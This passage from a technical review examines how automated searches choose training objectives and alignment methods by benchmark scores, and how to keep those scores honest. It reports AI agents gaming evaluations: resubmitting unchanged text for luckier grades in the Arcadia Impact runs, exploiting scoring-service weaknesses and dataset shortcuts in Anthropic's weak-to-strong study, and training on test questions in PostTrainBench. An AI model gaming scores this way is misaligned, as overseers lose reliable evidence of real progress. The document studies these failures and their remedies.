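where g and h are increasing functions. If h is the logarithm and g is the logarithm of the logistic function σ(x), this is DPO. Another version drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred run. Small neural networks represented the unknown functions. At each step, the search made 256 slightly different objectives, trained an ant with each and moved towards those that earned more reward.

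This setting allows the repeated runs that POISE lacked. Alfano and colleagues trained 25 ants with each objective and reported standard errors. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO averaged 1,519 points, the best hand-designed method 2,049 and the best discovered objective 3,417, with a standard error of 82. That gap is too large to be due to luck. But one objective discovered on data of mixed quality fell to −3,967 when 30% of the labels were wrong, so even an exact score is a poor guide to performance on data unlike those used in the search.

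When the search also learned g, the resulting objectives did well on the ant task but badly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suggest that these objectives had overfitted to the ant task, where the recorded runs cover most of the situations the ant can meet. Preference data cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write. The probabilities in the ant task also fell within a narrow range, and the learned functions behaved irregularly outside it. When g was fixed to its DPO form, the search mostly rediscovered existing methods.

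The researchers then built an objective by hand, using what they had learned from the ones discovered in the ant experiments. It starts with imitation of the preferred answers and gradually switches to preference training. They tested it on language models with AlpacaEval again, so the evidence that it helps them still comes from a single judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The best of three schedules beat DPO's plain win rate by 1.5 to 8.8 points in three comparisons. When win rates were controlled for length, it led by about one point in two comparisons and trailed by 1.9 in the third.

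A quick simulation can also screen candidates before training. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for preference objectives that train neural networks to solve routing and scheduling problems, where the cost of a solution can be calculated exactly. Each candidate first had to pass checks that required almost no training. Its code had to run quickly and give finite values, swapping the better and worse solutions had to reverse the direction of the update, and changing the units of cost could not change the loss. Any rule for weighting pairs also could not give every pair the same weight. The search then tested each remaining candidate in two short training runs, one starting from a new network and one from a partly trained network, so that an objective could not win only by speeding up early training. The final objectives gave lower costs than the hand-designed preference methods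 in all 12 settings, eight of which used problem sizes that were not used in the search. None of the experiments included language models. Screening can also reject a useful objective. DiscoPOP would fail the swap test for a pair with ρ = 2, because its loss slopes down at 2 and up at −2, yet it trained reasonably good models.

### The argument over coverage

The main objection to choosing objectives by checkable answers is that correctness is only a small part of what people want from an assistant. A model can solve competition problems and still flatter its users, write rudely or help someone make a weapon, and POISE's six tests would not detect any of these faults.

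Correctness scores can even favour a kind of dishonesty. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on such rewards often makes models worse at judging how likely they are to be right. It proposes subtracting a penalty of (c − r)², where c is the model's stated confidence and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A 5% guess stated with complete confidence then scores −0.90 on average, while the same guess stated with 5% confidence scores slightly more than zero. A search could also use this score to choose among objectives, because the plain score rates a model that admits ignorance on half the problems the same as one that invents wrong answers to them.

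Some honest statements have no practical check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to say whether a program contains a bug. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input that makes the program fail, but no set of tests can prove the answer "correct", so a reward for "correct" also rewards bluffing. Let b be the reward for the uncheckable answer, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and p the model's initial success rate at finding valid evidence. In the paper's experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school maths, no run with p · r / b above 1 ended in constant bluffing, while most runs with a value well below 1 did.

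Near that threshold, the result depended on how the model improved during training. One experiment with logic puzzles compared a reward that depended on checking the evidence with one given at random, at the same average rate as at the start. All four models trained with the real check ended up answering honestly on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible, while all four trained with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. Increasing the reward for honesty did not always help. When p · r / b was 3, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy. POISE's variants also change the rewards for different kinds of failure, so they could change a model's honesty in ways that POISE's maths scores would not show.

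A maths test doesn't measure everything, but it is still useful for rejecting objectives that damage the model's abilities, which is hard to detect from short conversations. POISE's worst variant, GCE-GRPO, scored 14.1 Overall and solved no AIME problems. On MATH-500, which needs no raters or judge, its score fell from 72.4% to 53.0%, a drop far too large to be due to chance on 500 problems.

The same search can also take account of anything else a program can measure. In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues used POISE to look for algorithms that shortened answers without reducing accuracy. Four of the ten new variants gave shorter answers and a higher Overall score than GRPO, and the best cut the average length by 29%. Honesty and harm are harder to measure than length, but they also need to be measured alongside ability. For example, a model that could no longer answer anything after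 training would get full marks on a test that only penalises false statements.

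## Labelled test data as the score: Anthropic's weak-to-strong study of April 2026

Answer keys also exist outside maths. If people have already marked the better of two chat replies, a program can count how often a model picks the same one. Anthropic used this kind of score in a study published in April 2026, in which AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on true labels. Two researchers had reached 0.23 with existing methods.

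### Weak-to-strong supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed this problem as a stand-in for one that may arise later, when people have to train models whose work they cannot fully check. A small model takes the place of the people and labels the training data for a larger one. If the larger model can already do the task, flawed labels may be enough to bring out that ability. But the larger model could also learn to copy the small model's mistakes.

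The experiment needs three models. The weak teacher is a small model that has trained on true labels. The student is a large model that trains on the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the same large model after training on true labels. Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is that model's accuracy on the same test.

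Suppose the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that answers 75% correctly has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student at 60% has a PGR of 0, and one at 58%, which is worse than its teacher, has a PGR of −0.1.

On any one test, the teacher and the ceiling are the same for every candidate, so PGR ranks the candidates in the same order as plain accuracy. Dividing by the gap makes results on different tasks easier to compare, but it magnifies noise. With 1,000 test questions, the accuracy of the student in the example has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. That is 0.07 in PGR when the gap is 20 points, and 0.28 when the gap is 5 points.

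The training objective can greatly affect PGR. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With their smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median PGR across 22 language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, ordinary training on the teacher's labels usually gave a PGR of only about 0.1.

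### Nine agents and a scoring service

Wen and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained student models and read one another's findings on a shared forum. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. A training run with these models took less than two hours.

| Task | Source of training data and in-distribution test | Source of out-of-distribution test | Role in the study |
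|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the preferred chat reply | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 | Search |
| Decide whether a maths solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Transfer |
| Decide whether a program is correct | TACO, easy to medium | TACO, medium-hard to very hard | Transfer |

An in-distribution test contains new examples from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test contains examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as in source or difficulty. A method that has only learned the quirks of its training data should do worse on the OOD test. Wen and colleagues searched for methods on the chat data because it was the hardest to exploit, and reserved the maths and coding data to test whether the methods worked elsewhere.

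The agents' working environment contained no true labels. An agent could send its student's predictions to a scoring service any number of times, and the service returned the PGR each time.

Each agent also started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. In a comparison run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

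### What went into the 0.97

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which scored 0.23. The nine agents worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and cost about $18,000.

A lead of 0.74 is probably too large to be luck. If the test were as noisy as in the example above, with a standard error of 0.07, the best of a thousand equally good methods would score only about 0.2 too high. But 0.97 is still a selection score, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

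The true labels also helped in a way that would not be possible in the problem this experiment models. The students trained only on the teacher's labels, but the agents used scores based on the true labels to decide which methods to keep. Burns and colleagues had measured the gain from using true test labels only to pick the best moment to stop a single training run. Compared with stopping at the end, this raised PGR by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on the language tasks. They called it cheating and did not count it as a valid method. The agents had many more choices to make with the same information, because they were searching over whole training methods.

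This kind of search needs true labels for scoring, so nobody can run it on data that people can't label reliably. A method it has already produced could still be useful there if it works on data that played no part in its selection, so the transfer tests matter more than the 0.97 result.

A method may also raise PGR without making better use of the weak labels. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 students and combines their predictions. Combining models often improves accuracy whatever labels they were trained on. If the ceiling was a single model's accuracy, some of the recovered gap came from using 16 models instead of one.

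### Transfer to maths and coding

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas from the chat task to maths and coding. They could tune settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove parts of the method.

The best idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about half the 0.97 the idea had reached in the search, but still double that of the best method the researchers had tuned. The second idea scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before any training, which were much less accurate on coding than on maths.

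These results are better evidence than the chat score because the agents had not developed either idea on maths or coding data. But they cover only two ideas on two tasks, both with the same pair of Qwen models. If the researchers chose the settings that scored best on the transfer tests, the results would also be somewhat too high.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues next changed the model as well as the data, trying one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with chat preference data and the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

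Anthropic's summary describes the idea tested in the trial as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the search. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

EM posterior is meant to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better of two replies, using several wordings of the prompt and showing the replies in both orders, and turns the answers into a probability. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on pairs of that kind, and combines this error rate with the probability by Bayes' rule. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again, for two rounds in all.

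Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B and is right 70% of the time. The probability that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 55% chance, the same calculation gives 0.34. The label stays at B, with almost the same confidence as the teacher's record alone would justify.

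Wen and colleagues explain the result on Sonnet 4 in a similar way. On the production data, the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B. They did not try letting the model reason first, or other ways of scoring the replies.

That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. It resembles the reason the second idea failed on coding. In both cases, the method depended on the untrained strong model already being good at the task, as it was on the data the agents used to develop the method. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used in the search.

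### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

PGR needs no judge, but the agents still sometimes raised their scores by exploiting patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring service instead of solving the intended problem. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that did this. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to patch the environment.

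The researchers prepared for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the labels in a dataset without being part of the task. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone could not predict whether a program was correct. The OOD tests were another safeguard, but on maths and coding, ideas that exploited patterns in the data scored well on those tests too.

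An OOD test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. In the invented example, the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If people preferred the longer of two replies in 76% of the training pairs, a student that always picks the longer reply would have an accuracy of 76% on the in-distribution test and a PGR of 0.8. If the longer reply also won 76% of the time in the OOD test, the PGR there would also be 0.8, although the student had learned nothing about quality. If the longer reply won only half the time, the PGR would fall to −0.5 and the problem would be obvious.

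Splitting data by difficulty or topic may not remove a shortcut that comes from how the dataset was built. Both coding tests in the study drew on the same collection and differed mainly in difficulty.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in widely used out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking a phrase from a passage. They measured each model's reliance on a shortcut by comparing its accuracy on questions that the shortcut could solve with its accuracy on the other questions. They then checked whether ordinary test scores ranked the models in the same order as this direct measure.

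Scores on the in-distribution test had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the direct measure. Three of the five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets did better, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.81, but the correlation was only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. Choosing a model by its score on some of the OOD datasets could pick one that relied on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model did.

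Shared shortcuts are part of the reason. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on the OOD datasets, most relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about as much as a model trained on SQuAD, or more. But this doesn't explain everything, because TriviaQA was the best of the five datasets for detecting shortcuts, even though training on it produced one of the models that relied on them most. This makes it hard to predict which OOD test will be useful without measuring it against known shortcuts.

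*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a similar criticism of popular OOD benchmarks more generally. On many of them, models that do better in distribution also do better out of distribution, and ordinary training often beats methods meant to improve robustness. The paper argues this happens because the benchmarks do not change the correlations that would cause harm.

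Averages can also hide a failure that is present in the data, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of OOD examples, a model that relies only on that shortcut scores 90% but gets all the other examples wrong. Reporting scores for separate groups of examples would reveal this, provided the team knows how to group them.

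### Several domains during the search, new data afterwards

Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work on several domains and datasets during the search, and that researchers then test the winning ideas on entirely new datasets.

The first part of the advice makes the choice of winner less likely to depend on a quirk of one dataset. If the search had included coding from the start, the second idea's poor result there would have counted against it. A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), provides direct evidence for testing more widely. A method obtained there by searching on a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it.

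Each added domain requires another training run for every candidate, though, and each new dataset may contain its own shortcuts. Adding the maths and coding data to this search would have given the agents two more sets of patterns to exploit. An agent could write a method that uses a different shortcut in each domain, but requiring the same method and settings in every domain would make that harder. A team could also rank each method by its lowest PGR across the domains, applying the same worst-score rule as with several judges.

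New datasets are still needed after such a search, because its domains are no longer held out. Different people should collect and label them in a different way, since harder questions from the old source may contain the same shortcuts. The team should also fix the method and its settings before seeing any scores. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2023. They checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but held out about half of their language tasks and GPT-4, their largest model, throughout the project.

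Even then, someone has to decide whether the new data are different enough and whether the method solves the intended problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites the April study as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric. It argues that people still have to judge whether a better score reflects a real improvement and whether that improvement will carry over to other settings. It also warns that optimisation tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Anthropic could disqualify only the exploits it found, so the entries it kept may contain others that it missed.

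Reading the methods gives some protection. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas were understandable, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect such ideas to become harder to understand and check if future searches reward only the score, and suggest training the agents to explain their methods clearly.

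## Repeated submissions to the same test: the Arcadia Impact runs

In the weak-to-strong study, an agent could query the scoring service as often as it liked. If scores are noisy, an agent can raise its score without improving its work by submitting the same work again and keeping the better result. In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, caught Claude agents doing this in two quite different tasks.

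In each run, four to six agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours, and made as many as a couple of hundred submissions. The team's software scored every submission on a held-out metric and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's work. They also saw the scores and acted on them, so the metric was not truly held out.

### The same text, 5.75 and 3.0

In one task, which involved no training, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had picked up their opinions from Claude. Language-model judges graded the drafts, and part of each grade came from a debate about the draft. The agents soon discovered that the same text had scored 5.75 in one debate and 3.0 in another, while scores across all the drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33. From then on they mostly resubmitted unchanged text, hoping to get a higher grade by chance. After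 about 150 submissions, little had changed in the post except wording and sentence order.

Resubmitting the same text made sense under the scoring rule. Two scores that differ by 2.75 suggest a standard deviation of 2.75 / √2 = 1.94 around a mean of 4.38. By the winner's-curse formula, the best of ten identical submissions would score about 4.38 + 1.54 × 1.94 = 7.4, roughly the highest score any draft received. The estimate is probably too high, because one of the two scores was the lowest of the run. Even so, an agent could expect a higher score from ten retries than from improving the text.

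Arcadia's researchers intervened three times, but none of the interventions removed the reward for resubmitting. When the researchers asked for new ideas, the agents made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed the scoring weights, the agents worked out that half the score now came from the debate, staged their own debates and concluded that the scores were noisy. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that one researcher had written independently. The agents submitted it, saw a low score and dropped it.

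A second run, with a different Claude model and no interventions, went much the same way. One agent that restarted with an empty memory did collect new data, but it went back to optimizing for the score when it lost first place.

This evidence is thin because it comes from two runs of one task, described by the team that designed it. The team also fixed the conclusion in advance, and suspects that this made the behaviour more likely, because agents told to argue for one side may infer that misrepresentation is acceptable.

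### A noisy metric without a judge

The other task was closer to a search for a training method. The agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in the missing members of a bundle. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed coherent. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well.

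The team then looked at its check-ins, in which it copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy about its goal. One agent decided that the differences among its best configurations were mostly noise. It still made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row, because only its highest score would count. It said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. Another agent dismissed the public metric as uninformative and worked directly on the held-out one.

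An agent's account of its own motives may be wrong, but this one fits what the agent submitted. Judges have their own biases, but resubmitting tends to raise an agent's recorded score under any noisy scoring method if the leaderboard keeps the highest result.

### The 39 flagged methods

Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which agents trained small models to behave more safely, provides a larger sample. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a re-run of a method that already worked well. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

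The rate may be lower than in Arcadia's runs partly because submitting an entry took more effort than resending a text. Each method had to pass a code review and train a model for about 30 minutes. The monitor may also have missed some cases, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Re-running a model is good practice if the researchers average the results, but it becomes cheating when only the highest score counts. Honest searches are also subject to the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own top scores, each of which was the best of roughly 150.

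### Averages instead of best scores

The simplest remedy is to rank each candidate by the mean of several fresh scores, so that resubmitting unchanged work gains nothing on average. The mean should exclude the score that first drew attention to the candidate, as with the old votes on Chatbot Arena.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the size of this excess in *Athanor*. Their system lets agents turn a base model into an assistant, and in its main test four Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked together for 104 hours. The agents noticed that their best scores tended to be too high, so they evaluated 23 of their best models again. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the mean of the later ones. The average excess was 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported the final model's mean over three evaluations, 66.1, rather than the best single score from the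 search, 66.9.

A full evaluation in this campaign took about 26 minutes, and the agents requested 255 of them for 174 models. Scoring every model three times would have taken 522 evaluations. Rescoring only the leading models takes far fewer, and their scores are the most likely to be inflated. For training objectives, some of the new scores should come from new training runs.

### Why a held-out test wears out

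Even if the same model always gets the same score, so that resubmitting it is pointless, a test becomes less reliable as different models are submitted, because every score reveals something about the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on machine learning competitions, where contestants submit lists of predicted labels. The attacker submits k random lists for a test with n hidden yes-or-no labels and keeps the lists that are at least 50% correct. For each label, the attacker's final list uses the majority answer among the lists kept.

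With 4,000 labels, the accuracy of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, so the kept lists average about 50.6%. The majority vote combines their small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the final list scores about 61%, although the attacker knows nothing about the task and would score 50% on new data. The best single list of the 1,000 would score only about 52.6%. The attacker's gain grows roughly with √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions doubles it.

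An agent searching for training objectives has no reason to submit random labels. But if it keeps every change that raises its score, it also adapts to the test, though less efficiently than it would by submitting random labels. The instruction-rewriting loops that Hu and Tang studied are an example.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) limits this damage according to how much information the agent has learned from the test. If everything it has learned fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b possible histories, so the agent could submit at most 2^b different candidates next. The chance that the next score is misleading is therefore at most 2^b times the chance for a candidate chosen in advance.

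By a standard bound, the chance that a score on 4,000 items is off by more than 5 points is at most about 4 in a billion for a candidate chosen in advance. Each exact score has 4,001 possible values, so it reveals up to about 12 bits of information. For a candidate chosen after seeing two such scores, the limit rises to about 7%, and after three it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the test returned only yes or no, the limit would still be below 5% after 23 answers. These are worst cases, and real tests usually stay reliable for longer, but they are the reason the next two remedies return less information.

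### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, returns a new score only when a submission beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With scores from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.01, the reported best score can rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions the agents make.

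When a leaderboard returns full scores, its error under attack can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 50 submissions to 2,500 on the same test multiplies √(k/n) by about 7 and the Ladder's bound by about 1.26.

A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, to the standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the current best. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and on 40 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The margin is then about 1.6 percentage points, so the new model needs at least seven more correct answers than the old one. This margin is lenient, because a new model that is only as good as the current best would exceed it about 16% of the time.

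Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website. The rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack, in which its scores stayed close to the truth.

The Ladder gives no credit for improvements smaller than its margin. If most candidates differ by less than that, as they may in a search over similar losses, the agents get almost no guidance. It also relies on exact scoring. If a judge regrades every submission, an unchanged text can beat the margin by luck. The program could store the grade of each text and return it for exact copies, but an agent could still get a new grade by moving a comma.

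Giving each contestant a separate Ladder works only if nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their results resemble one contestant with several accounts, so a fleet of six with separate Ladders would need about six times as much data. The alternative is to use one Ladder for the whole fleet.

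### Noisy answers and submission caps

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues needs two datasets, one that the agents may study and one that stays hidden. For each candidate, the program compares its scores on both. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the program returns the score on the open data, so the agent learns only that the hidden score is close to it. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

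A candidate that generalises well therefore reveals little about the hidden data and uses none of the budget. In theory, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden dataset, as long as few of them overfit.

The formal guarantee requires a lot of data, though. By the paper's formula, a team needs about 55 million hidden items to get every answer within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, for 100 candidates of which up to ten overfit. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the true requirement may be much lower, but a team with a few hundred items can copy the procedure without getting the guarantee. If the leaderboard keeps the highest answer, the added noise also creates a new way to win by luck.

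Submission caps are easier to apply. Blum and Hardt report that Kaggle limits the rate of resubmission and, to some extent, the precision of its scores. Allowing 10 submissions instead of 100 reduces the amount luck is expected to add to the best score from about 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.5, and it reduces the gain from the voting attack by a factor of about three. It also removes nine-tenths of the chances to find a real improvement. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because agents that share their scores could otherwise pool their allowances.

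### When agents can reach the test data

None of these rules helps if the agents can find the test questions and train on them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small base model on a single benchmark. The agents could search the web for data but were not allowed to train on the test.

A language model then checked the code and data from each run. In an extended set of runs, it flagged 23 cases across five agents. The agents had trained on the test questions themselves, near-copies of them, or data derived from them. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues gave each flagged run the score of the untrained base model, which cancelled any gain. Their checker may miss violations or flag clean runs. Not every violation was deliberate, as one agent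 kept using data that was labelled for training but contained the test questions.

Telling agents not to cheat has only a small effect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that worked on the public test but not on a hidden one. Judges classified 60.2% of runs as cheating when the instructions did not mention validity, and 54.0% when the instructions warned against such shortcuts.

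The hidden test was more useful. On the task scored by accuracy, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points from the public test to the hidden one in runs classified as cheating, and by 0.5 points in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their classifications were not independent of this gap. But a team can measure such a gap in its own runs without knowing which shortcut an agent used.

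### Athanor's twin suite

Zhou and colleagues used a hidden test of this kind, which they scored only after their campaign. The agents worked on a development suite of six tasks. They did not know about a second suite, which contained a twin for each task that measured the same ability with different material. Before the campaign, the researchers decided to choose the final model by its development score.

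The table shows the development score followed by the twin score, in per cent, for the agents' model and the assistant Alibaba built from the same family of base models.

| Ability | Development task and its twin | Agents' model | Alibaba's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Contests from early 2025; contests from November 2025 on | 38.4, 33.3 | 44.2, 42.5 |
| Logic | Two separate halves of one puzzle collection | 63.0, 62.5 | 79.5, 77.7 |
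| Code | Problems from 2024; problems from 2025 | 51.1, 37.9 | 45.1, 33.6 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro; SuperGPQA | 70.4, 43.3 | 64.1, 36.5 |
| Following instructions | IFEval; IFBench | 85.2, 37.6 | 84.1, 30.3 |
| Multi-step action | Four types of household task in a text game; two other types | 95.6, 74.7 | 81.8, 66.8 |
| Mean | | 67.3, 48.2 | 66.5, 47.9 |

The agents' model scored 19.1 points lower on the twins than on the development suite. Alibaba's model, which the agents had no part in training, scored 18.6 points lower, so most of the drop comes from harder questions rather than overfitting. The agents' model led by 0.8 points on the development suite and 0.3 on the twins, and neither lead is distinguishable from zero. This comparison could hide some overfitting if Alibaba had also tuned its model on these well-known benchmarks.

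Results on single tasks changed more than the mean did. On multi-step action, the agents' lead shrank from 13.8 points to 7.9. Some of what their model learned may have been specific to the four task types in the development suite, although single-task scores are also noisier.

A sealed test requires a second suite of tasks, and it gives researchers no guidance during the search. It is hard to use twice, partly because agents with web access, like these, could read about the second suite once it is published. The two suites can also share a flaw, particularly when both draw on one collection, as the logic puzzles do. Neither suite tested safety or honesty.

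## A suite of safety and honesty benchmarks: Anthropic's study of August 2026

Chen and colleagues used tests of safety and honesty as the score in their August 2026 study. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to correct ten common failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A later version of the report changed "Reliably Mitigate" in the title to "Mitigate Well-characterized".

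For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. These five could use any training objective and build their own data, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions. Each wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and approved or rejected it. A separate program scored each trained model and posted the result on a shared leaderboard. The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the questions.

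An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus GPU time. Each method took half an hour of training and up to about 30 minutes of scoring.

### The closed fraction and the geometric mean

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each one by

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

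where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. For example, one small Llama model started at 0.577 on RAGTruth, which tests whether a model sticks to a given source. A trained version that scored 0.75 would have a closed fraction of 0.173 / 0.423, or 0.41. The formula works like PGR in the April study, with a perfect score as the ceiling.

The total is the geometric mean of the closed fractions. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three fractions. If the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, the total is zero. The table shows invented results on three benchmarks, each with a baseline of 0.5.

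| Method | Scores | Closed fractions | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.90, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B, with luck on the third benchmark | 0.95, 0.95, 0.535 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

An ordinary average would select B, which does nothing about a third of the problem, but the geometric mean selects A. Like the worst-score rule for several judges, the geometric mean prevents a large gain in one place from making up for a failure in another.

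As the last row shows, the geometric mean is very sensitive to noise when one closed fraction is near zero. With 200 test questions, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is about 0.035, so B would reach 0.535 or more by chance about one time in six. A score of 0.535 raises its total from 0 to 0.38. Rescoring the leaders is therefore more important with this method.

A single total can also hide large differences between benchmarks. The best method for reducing sycophancy closed 26% of the gap overall, but it closed 68% on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third.

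### Sycophancy, deception and concealed uncertainty

Programs scored some benchmarks by fixed rules, such as matching an answer or comparing the probabilities a model gives to several options. For others, a language model graded free-form answers or whole conversations. A suite of benchmarks therefore reduces dependence on judges but does not remove it. Before accepting each benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers to check that the labels were right and that the questions brought out the behaviour being tested.

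For sycophancy, the agents' score combined two parts of SycophancyEval, from the 2023 paper on why raters favour agreement, with part of ELEPHANT. In the first part of SycophancyEval, the user mentions a wrong belief while asking a factual question, and a sycophantic model goes along with it. In the second, the model comments on a piece of writing, and a sycophantic model praises it more if the user says they like it. The ELEPHANT questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict, and a sycophantic model tells them they did nothing wrong. The held-out benchmark was SYCON-Bench, in which the user builds a false claim into a question and keeps pressing it over several turns.

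The factual questions come closest to the study's definition of sycophancy, which is caving to the user's belief instead of holding to the truth. On this benchmark, the best method closed only about 8% of the gap.

For deception, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to make false statements. The model may deny a fact it knows, continue a text that starts from a false claim, or write disinformation on request. MASK compares the model's statements under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. The held-out test, DeceptionBench, gives the model different incentives to deceive.

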